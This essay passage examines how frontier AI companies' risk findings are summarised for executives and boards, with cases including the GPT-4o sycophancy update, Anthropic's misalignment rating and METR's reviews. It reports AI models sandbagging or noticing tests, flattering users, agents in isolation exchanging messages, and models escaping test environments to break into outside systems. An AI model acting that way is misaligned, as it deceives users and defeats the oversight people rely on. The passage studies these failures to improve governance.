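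Whether to accept the remaining risk is a separate judgment. OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, but its framework does not quantify those levels. It does require the company to document why the risk is acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that justification. Knowing those conditions would be especially useful to a board, because directors could watch for them after the release.

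They would also need to know which definition of harm the company used. The older framework covers only harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The newer one includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. A cyberattack that killed 200 people would count as a systemic risk under the newer framework, but its death toll would be too low to count as severe harm under the older one.

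### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) relies on a risk report that the company publishes every three to six months rather than with each release. The report covers all the models that Anthropic has released publicly and some that it uses only internally. When the company releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it publishes a separate risk analysis at the same time. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December.

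The company's experts assess the risks and draft the report. They ask colleagues to look for weak methods and missing evidence, and usually consult trusted outsiders. The draft and the feedback go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who oversees the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for plans to develop or deploy models. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors.

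Passing on the feedback is probably the most useful part of this procedure, because it could preserve the kind of dissent that Thiokol left out of its fax before the Challenger launch. An evaluator's objection should reach the executives and the board alongside the report it criticises. But the policy does not specify whether they get every comment in full, so someone could still shorten and soften detailed objections before passing them on.

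Anthropic's board normally learns of the decision after the executives have made it. The executives need explicit approval from the board and the trust only if "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Suppose rivals' models already create a 1.9% chance of a catastrophic attack over the next year, and releasing Anthropic's model would raise this to 2%. The total risk is high, but the company could argue that its model adds only 0.1 percentage points. A board has good reason to examine that argument, because every company in the industry could make it at the same time.

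The policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role. The Responsible Scaling Officer makes judgment calls on how to interpret the policy and is also one of the two people whose decision might need approval, so the officer may end up deciding whether approval is needed.

Anthropic used to rely more on rules set in advance. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not have adequate safeguards ready before a model reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October 2024 it replaced prespecified evaluations with an argument that a model was far enough from the capability thresholds, partly because its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This improves the tests, but a limit is harder to change after the results come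 in if the board approved it before seeing them.

It has become harder to show that a model is below a risk threshold. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that confidently ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". A board that reads only "threshold not crossed" would not know whether the company reached this conclusion easily or after a long argument.

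Outside review could help, but Anthropic requires it only if a report covers a model that has crossed that threshold and omits too much for a public reader to judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review. The policy allows reviewers to receive the report up to a week after the board does and asks them to comment within 30 days. The executives will usually have decided by then. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing outside reviews before the board's own.

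| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Main document | Capabilities Report, plus a Safeguards Report where needed | Risk report every three to six months, plus updates for much more capable models |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | Internal experts, with feedback from colleagues |
| Who decides | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Role of the board | Can review or reverse a decision | Learns of the decision, but must approve it if marginal risk plays a major role |

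### Google's critical and tracked levels

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", roughly equivalent to the other companies' thresholds. According to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026), Google added lower "tracked" levels for CBRN weapons and misalignment in September 2026. A lower level can show executives that a model is getting closer to a critical level, which OpenAI's broad Tier 1 cannot do.

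Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses a model against both kinds of level. The executive summary is about three pages long, while the assessment of CBRN risks alone is about ten. That assessment has separate sections on independent testing and on whether the model noticed it was being tested or deliberately underperformed. If the model did either, a reassuring score could be worthless, so someone who read only the summary would need to know what the testers concluded about both.

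Google also planned to move 90 specialists who assess the risks of its Gemini models out of DeepMind in September 2026, according to Darth Sahara (2026), in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind*, a report on a Russian technology site. Their new department handles public policy and government relations. Assessors may find it easier to criticise a model when they no longer report to the people who built it. But a policy department also has a reason to want favourable results, because it has to persuade governments that Google's models are safe.

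### How a test result changes on the way up

None of these companies publishes every document that a result passes through, so this example is invented. A company uses 50 tasks to test whether a model can break into computer systems. It has decided in advance that a score of 40% or more would mean the model needs stronger safeguards. The model solves 18 tasks, or 36%.

| Document | What its reader learns |
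|---|---|
| Test logs | The model solved 18 of 50 tasks, with one attempt at each. The test software crashed during five of the failures |
| Capability report, 40 pages | The score was 36%, with a 95% confidence interval of 23% to 51%. Two of the six evaluators think the model has reached the threshold |
| Advisory group's recommendation, two pages | "The model scored 36%, below the 40% threshold. We considered the software crashes and judged the result valid." |
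| Chief executive's briefing, one slide | "Cyber: below threshold. No new safeguards needed." |
| Note to the board | "All evaluations complete. Released with existing safeguards." |

The advisory group's recommendation omits the error range. A model whose true success rate was exactly 40% would solve 18 or fewer tasks about a third of the time, so this score is weak evidence that the model is below the threshold. The company would need about 550 tasks to narrow the range to four percentage points on either side. It might reasonably decide that this would take too long, but the chief executive should know that the result was close.

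The evaluators' disagreement over the five crashes disappears at the same point. Four evaluators counted the crashes as failures, while the other two left them out, which gives 18 successes in 45 tasks, or exactly 40%. The decision therefore depends on how to count five tasks, and the chief executive cannot learn from "judged the result valid" that a third of the evaluators would have counted them differently.

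The recommendation also leaves out **elicitation**, the effort testers put into drawing out what a model can do. Suppose the model can always solve 12 of the tasks, has a 40% chance per attempt of solving each of another 15, and can never solve the remaining 23. With one attempt at each task, it would solve 18 on average (12 + 0.4 × 15). With five attempts, its chance of solving each of the 15 uncertain tasks rises to 92% (1 − 0.6⁵), so it would solve about 26 tasks on average, or 52%. A hacker can usually tell whether an attack has worked and has no reason to stop after one failed attempt.

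In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving a model several attempts and keeping the best, or having it reason step by step. Anthropic had noted this in its internal capability report and thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

OpenAI aims to test with the most powerful settings, the best available tools and a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find better methods. If a model is "sandbagging", or deliberately doing worse on a test than it could, OpenAI's policy is to find a way around the behaviour or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability. But someone summarising the result can easily shorten "at least 36%" to "36%", and then report it as "below threshold".

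The chief executive's slide had room for a better version:

> The model solved 36% of tasks, just under our 40% threshold, but we allowed only one attempt at each. The true rate could be as high as 51%, and more attempts would probably raise it. Two of six evaluators think the model has reached the threshold.

Under OpenAI's procedure, the advisory group could respond to this result by asking for a deep dive. It could also treat the model as having crossed the threshold, because the test does not rule that out.

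### Safety cases for AI models

If a model crosses a threshold, the release decision depends on how well the safeguards work, and a single figure can be misleading. Suppose a filter blocks 99% of requests for help with a cyberattack. If each request has an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who sends 100 differently worded requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Banning the account after ten requests lowers that chance to just under 10%, but someone who can open ten accounts can still send 100 requests, which raises it to 63% again.

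An executive therefore needs to know how the safeguards work together. Engineers in other industries set this out in a safety case, like the one for the Nimrod aircraft. OpenAI does something similar by linking safeguards to claims and suggesting how staff could test each one. For people who might misuse a model, it lists three claims:

| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| People cannot get the model to help with a harmful task | Experts try to get around its refusals |
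| If they do get help, the company will stop them before they cause too much harm | Tests of how reliably and quickly monitors catch misuse |
| The people with access will not misuse the model | Gradual release to more users, with careful monitoring |

For each plausible known route to severe harm, staff have to show that at least one of these claims deals with it. In the filter example, they might combine the first two claims and cite a test in which experts tried to open new accounts without being noticed. If the experts had managed to open ten, a reader could see which part of the argument was weak, which they couldn't tell from "99% effective".

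Anthropic has also moved towards this approach. It found a specific list of controls for future models "overly rigid", so its industry recommendations instead describe what a developer should make a "strong argument" for. This suits a technology that changes every few months, but it leaves more to a board's judgment, because directors can more easily check whether a company has installed a listed control than decide whether an argument is strong.

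An AI company could assume the conclusion of its safety case in advance, as happened with Nimrod's. Even a case that covers every known route to harm can miss an unknown one. According to Anthropic, AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind a risk assessment and might be capable of manipulating the evidence, a problem Nimrod's engineers did not have. Anthropic says assessors should carefully consider whether much of the key evidence is suspect. A chief executive would then have to ask who or what produced each result, as well as what it showed.

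### What companies have to report by law

Company policies like these have served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI. OpenAI explains in its newer framework how it complies with two sets of rules.

Under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, the company publishes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and documents its results for covered models in "transparency reports". It must also report certain critical safety incidents to the authorities. Under the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, it documents its assessment of a model in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it also uses for California.

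OpenAI must update a European report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined its case for accepting the risk, such as a serious incident or further training that made the model more capable. For its most capable models, it also considers every six months whether an update is necessary. The duty to update could help directors, because after the launch the company has to re-examine its original reasons for accepting the risk.

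A second board, at OpenAI's Irish subsidiary, formally oversees these risks for European purposes, but its directors still depend on the staff whose work they oversee.

Most of the duties OpenAI describes concern what it documents, publishes or tells regulators. Unlike the Basel Committee's standard for banks, they do not cover the summary that the company's chief executive or directors read. A company could write a thorough model report for the authorities and still give its leaders a slide that reads "below threshold".

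### Briefings that outsiders cannot see

OpenAI promises to publish information about its tests, the results and its reasons for major deployments, although it may summarise or redact them. Anthropic publishes its risk reports with redactions, acknowledges each redaction, and shares the full version with at least 200 employees, who are well placed to notice if the public version is misleading.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises to publish the briefing that its leaders read before they decide, and Anthropic does not promise to publish the internal feedback on its reports. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the chief executive reads the full report or a single page, whether that page includes error ranges and disagreements, or how often OpenAI's leadership rejects the Safety Advisory Group's advice. Executives may have received a less thorough briefing than a long public report suggests,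 or they may have heard every doubt in a meeting that left no public record.

About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review of whether it has followed its main procedures. The review does not cover "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that the risk report and the internal feedback reached the chief executive and the board but never ask any of them what they thought the results meant.

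## AI release decisions and risk reports on the public record

Outsiders rarely see the briefing behind an AI company's decision, but a public dispute, a failed release or an independent review sometimes reveals part of it. The best-documented examples come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### OpenAI's board in 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Within five days, Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

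The directors gave no examples at the time. Helen Toner, one of the three who left, gave several in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said Altman had repeatedly given directors inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so they could not tell how well those processes worked.

*The Optimist* (2025), Keach Hagey's biography of Altman, describes a possible example. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that a joint safety committee of OpenAI and Microsoft had approved three contentious additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the committee had approved only one. The directors also learned that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, but only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a board meeting.

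Altman said he disagreed strongly with Toner's recollection. He said that he had discussed release plans with the board, and that the model behind ChatGPT had been available for about eight months when the company launched ChatGPT as a "research preview". Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the dispute, wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues".

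The law firm WilmerHale also conducted a review for the new board, examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, and that the board did not fire him over concerns about product safety or security. This contradicts Toner less than it seems to, because directors can believe that every product is safe and still fire an executive whose word they cannot trust. OpenAI did not publish the full review, so the public cannot see the evidence for these findings.

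The old board had also relied partly on a summary when it acted, because the directors thought Sam Altman, the chief executive, was filtering what they heard. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four directors, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. In October 2025, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati, so the directors received those claims third-hand. He had not checked some of them with the people involved, and said he had since learned how important firsthand knowledge was.

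There is some evidence that OpenAI's directors now have more influence over releases. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the trial of Musk's lawsuit by Zico Kolter, who chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally requested delays to models, that its questions had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. The public does not know which models these were or what worried the committee. The committee's members are part-time, and the campaign group found no public evidence that they have their own staff, so they probably depend on the company for most of what they read.

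### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. OpenAI found that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Four days later OpenAI published a post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear. The post-mortem describes what the company knew before the release:

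| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | They seemed to like the update |
| Hands-on checks by expert testers | Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Evaluation for sycophancy | OpenAI did not have one |

OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the testers explicitly raised it. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The company therefore had to choose between good metrics and the testers' vague unease. It released the update because users had liked it, and later described the decision as "the wrong call".

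The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had partly trained the update on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy. User approval had therefore helped cause the problem, and OpenAI then used that approval as a reason to release the update. Suppose that, out of 100 users, flattery pleases 60, annoys 30 and encourages 10 to do something rash. If those 10 also click thumbs-up, the update gets 70% approval, which includes the people it harmed.

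Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries described a similar sequence of events in The New York Times (2025), based on interviews with current and former employees. They also reported that people who tried this version were more likely to return to ChatGPT daily, which gave the company a commercial reason to trust the numbers.

The people closest to the product had noticed something that nobody had measured, and the decision-makers sided with the people who had data. The same thing happened when Roger Boisjoly worried about the cold before the Challenger launch.

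OpenAI's most important change was its promise to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to build evaluations for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try models early, and announce even subtle updates. A better-written summary would not have had the same effect as the first change, because the people who chose to release the update already knew the testers were uneasy. OpenAI did not say who those people were or publish the testers' comments, so outsiders cannot judge how clear the warning was.

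### Anthropic's rating for misalignment

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, covers the risks from the models the company had as of 15 July. It discusses three dangers: misaligned models that sabotage the organisations using them, AI that automates research, and chemical and biological weapons. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims that a reasonable, fully informed person would object to. The report is 186 pages long, and its executive summary of findings takes up about four pages.

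Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" in February to "low" in August. It cited recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, according to *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an article on the technology news site TNW. In July, Anthropic had itself disclosed three incidents in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during tests. It wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, and that it had raised the rating because it was less certain of them.

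A director who saw only the new word could not tell whether the models had become more dangerous or the company had become less sure. Greater danger might call for stronger safeguards, and less certainty for better tests.

Anthropic supports its one-word rating with a more careful argument, which divides the main risk into known misalignment, unknown misalignment that appears in many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular ones. For each, the risk is the probability that the misalignment exists, multiplied by the harm it would do and the share of that harm that would get past the safeguards. But Anthropic mostly estimates these terms in words rather than numbers. It calls severe unknown misalignment that appears in many situations "very unlikely", and says the company is "somewhat likely" to mitigate the harm.

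Readers interpret words for likelihood very differently, and multiplying their estimates makes the differences larger. Suppose one reader takes "very unlikely" to mean 2% and assumes that 30% of the harm would get past the safeguards, while another assumes 10% and 45%. Their products are 0.6% and 4.5%, a more than sevenfold difference, and neither figure accounts for how bad the harm would be.

In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi points out that, by Anthropic's own ratings, the overall risk could not have been "very low". Anthropic rates one component, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as "low", and the total cannot be smaller than one of its parts. The blogger still thought better of Anthropic after reading the company's report, because it had voluntarily disclosed alarming facts.

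Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, to check the draft for omissions. The model had access to internal documents, code and staff messages, and took 24 minutes. It noted its conflict of interest and called the section on misalignment largely faithful, but wrote that part of it was "more reassuring than the full record supports". A mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, and some evaluations had leaked into the training data. Anthropic had also completely redacted an incident that the model considered among the most informative about alignment.

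Anthropic published the model's review and called its criticisms fair, but did not rewrite the section. It said the first two points would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time. Readers also learned from the review that senior people had argued both for and against raising the rating. But the review was a limited check, because the company chose the reviewer, gave it access and decided whether to publish the result.

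### Eleven months without biological-weapons filters

In May 2025 Anthropic began running filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. Until April 2026, a fault left the filters off on the platforms where outside contractors test and rate the models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and had about 133 million exchanges with the models. The fault also turned off the logging of suspicious conversations, so no one could be alerted to them.

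Anthropic wrote its February report during this period. The report did not include the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so anyone who relied on it would have overestimated what the filters covered. In August, Anthropic revised its February rating from "very low" to "low".

To find out whether anyone had misused the models, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message that people had sent. TNW gives the results:

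| Conversations that the model flagged as high-risk | Number |
|---|---|
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From contractors who were deliberately testing the safeguards | 378 |
| All others | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff read all 62 conversations in the last group and a random 30 of the 378. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

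That conclusion is plausible, but a one-line summary would leave out two weaknesses. If 34 of the 378 conversations had involved real misuse, a random sample of 30 would still have missed them all about 5% of the time. Staff also read only conversations that the model had flagged, so the result depends on how much misuse the model failed to flag.

Anthropic wrote that the discovery made it more likely that "other, similar issues unknown to us" existed. An outside tip in April 2026 had already revealed another failure on the same platforms. For several weeks, that failure had let a few contractors use models outside their assigned work. As with the missing bolts on the Boeing 737 MAX, the problem did not appear in reports to senior people because nobody had written it down.

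Anthropic changed two of its capability thresholds between the February and August reports. The threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to apply to a model that could "significantly help" dangerous people, and now applies to one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic wrote in August that its models might give dangerous people significant help but did not meet the new threshold. It described the change in the report, but a board that read only "threshold not crossed" in both reports might think nothing had changed. Readers of JPMorgan's 2012 accounts similarly could not tell that a new model had lowered the bank's Value-at-Risk, because JPMorgan did not describe the change there.

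### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed parts of both reports:

| Review | What METR examined | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Automated research, in the February report | Very low | Agreed |
| October 2026 | Misalignment, in the August report | Low | Agreed, as a best guess |
| November 2026 | Automated research, in the August report | Low | Agreed |

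A summary saying only that METR agreed with Anthropic in all three of these reviews would be true but would omit most of METR's findings.

In May, METR concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its own rating. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how staff used its models. METR objected that the survey had too few respondents, overly coarse answer options, and badly framed questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the rating based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed only because of later evidence, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public sign that the model could automate research.

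The miscounted answer probably mattered less than the size of the survey. If 16 people had answered and none thought the model could replace a researcher, as many as 17% of all staff might still have thought it could. Leaving out one blank answer would raise that limit only to 18%, whereas 100 answers would lower it to 3%.

Most of this evidence was not public. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the February report relied substantially on internal evaluations, monitoring and the survey, and gave only summaries of the survey results, so an ordinary reader could not have found the missing answer. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed a separate Anthropic report on sabotage by the same model, and similarly accepted the rating while finding several of the supporting claims weak.

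The October review was more critical. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

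The reason for a low risk rating can matter as much to a decision-maker as the rating itself. A rating that is low because the safeguards work may stay low when the company trains a stronger model, but one that is low because the current model is not capable enough to cause harm could be out of date within months.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither. The reviewers said they had not changed any conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments.

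METR had much more access for its November reviews, including a private version of the August report and extensive internal data. Anthropic had written that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that the report understated the acceleration and that the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

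A single overall score can obscure a large change in a specific ability. Thezvi points out that an unreleased model, which Anthropic calls Model 2, scored only about 1.5 points higher than Mythos 5 on Anthropic's general capabilities index. But on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. An executive who wanted to know whether AI was speeding up research would learn much more from the second comparison.

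On 10 November, five days after METR published its reviews, Anthropic announced in an amended filing with US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this conclusion on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones, so it did not concede that METR was right about the July models.

METR published a longer study of the acceleration, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They could publish their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI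 developers.

This concern is reasonable, since publishing a faster way to do AI research could increase the risk that METR was assessing. But the redactions leave other readers with METR's conclusions and only part of the evidence behind them, which is an agreed form of uncertainty absorption. METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers could at least see where the gaps were. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment as well as its honesty.

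Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that outside reviewers cannot solve this problem alone. Companies do not usually make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could prove true or false, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. An auditor can count the answers to a survey but has no similar way to check whether a risk rating of "low" is correct.

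Outside review can turn up facts as well as opinions. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts, which staff found only while assembling material for METR, an outside reviewer. Those transcripts contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

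### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

METR also investigated the break-in at Hugging Face. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and carried out the break-in. Not For Private Gain lists several earlier warnings. In May one team noticed that AI agents that should have been isolated from each other were exchanging messages, but nobody understood what this meant. On 27 June staff linked suspicious activity to the test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The group could not establish whether the board's safety committee heard about any of this before the break-in.

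Around the end of September, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) covered reports that some material might have gone to an outside AI safety organisation.

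The researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, responded with an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, including the board committee. They wrote that they had followed the company's working norms and had not been the source of a leak to the news site The Information. They worried that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly or work with outside experts.

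*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI responded to the controversy over its firing of three safety researchers with an internal memo and a public statement. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

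Korbak said OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and believed OpenAI had fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still share something the rules forbid, and a company can enforce a real rule more harshly against people who have become inconvenient. OpenAI has not said publicly what the researchers shared or which rule they broke, so outsiders cannot decide between the accounts.

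Whichever account is correct, the dismissals could make OpenAI's remaining researchers more cautious about passing on bad news, because they have seen three colleagues lose their jobs without learning exactly where the limit is. If the rule is sound, OpenAI could reduce this effect by telling employees what they may share with an evaluator and who can approve sharing anything else. The researchers also asked for clear procedures.

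### The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team

OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026, but they agree on much of what happened. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) originally repeated the newspaper's report. TNW later added OpenAI's denial and admitted it should have asked the company for comment first.

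The Financial Times reported that senior staff in existing teams had taken over responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI's spokesperson said the leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all report to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. The dispute is therefore largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness, moved to a narrower job studying AI that improves itself. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

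The arrangement could help or harm the company's risk summaries. Specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems sooner and report them through fewer layers, but they may also find it harder to criticise a product that their own colleagues want to release. And if three specialists each report a modest risk, someone still has to consider the risks together. After the change, the process could still lead to an unwelcome conclusion, as OpenAI slowed work on its Astra model that August because of the model's cyber abilities.

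### Sorting the cases

The four ways a finding can fail to change a decision fit some of these cases better than others:

| Case | Most likely failure | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | Never sent, or softened | Altman and the later board dispute Toner's account |
| GPT-4o update | Overruled | The testers' warning was vague, so it may also have been unclear |
| Anthropic's missing filters | Never sent | Nobody had noticed the gap, so there was no finding to withhold |
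| Anthropic's February rating for automated research | Unclear | Its leaders may have known how weak the survey was |
| Anthropic's August rating for misalignment | Unclear to outside readers | Its leaders may have heard the full argument |
| Early warnings before the Hugging Face attack | Unclear | Senior managers' knowledge is not public |
| OpenAI's dismissals and the Preparedness dispute | None shown | Either could make future warnings less likely to reach leaders |

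GPT-4o is the clearest case because OpenAI has said it knew about the warning and released the update anyway. Classifying the other cases depends on what particular people knew, and the evidence for that is missing or disputed. METR's reviews show weaknesses in Anthropic's published arguments but do not show that its chief executive or board misunderstood the risk.

We also cannot use these cases to estimate how often AI companies' leaders get poor summaries, because we know about them only through publicity. Suppose a company makes 100 release decisions, and its leaders get a misleading summary for ten of them. Three of those ten become public scandals, and so does one of the other 90. Outsiders would see four cases, three with misleading summaries, and might conclude that 75% of decisions had one when the true figure is 10%.

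Public disclosure can also make a more open company look worse. Anthropic disclosed its missing filters voluntarily, and TNW found no rival that had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Other companies may have had no such gap, or may not have looked for one.
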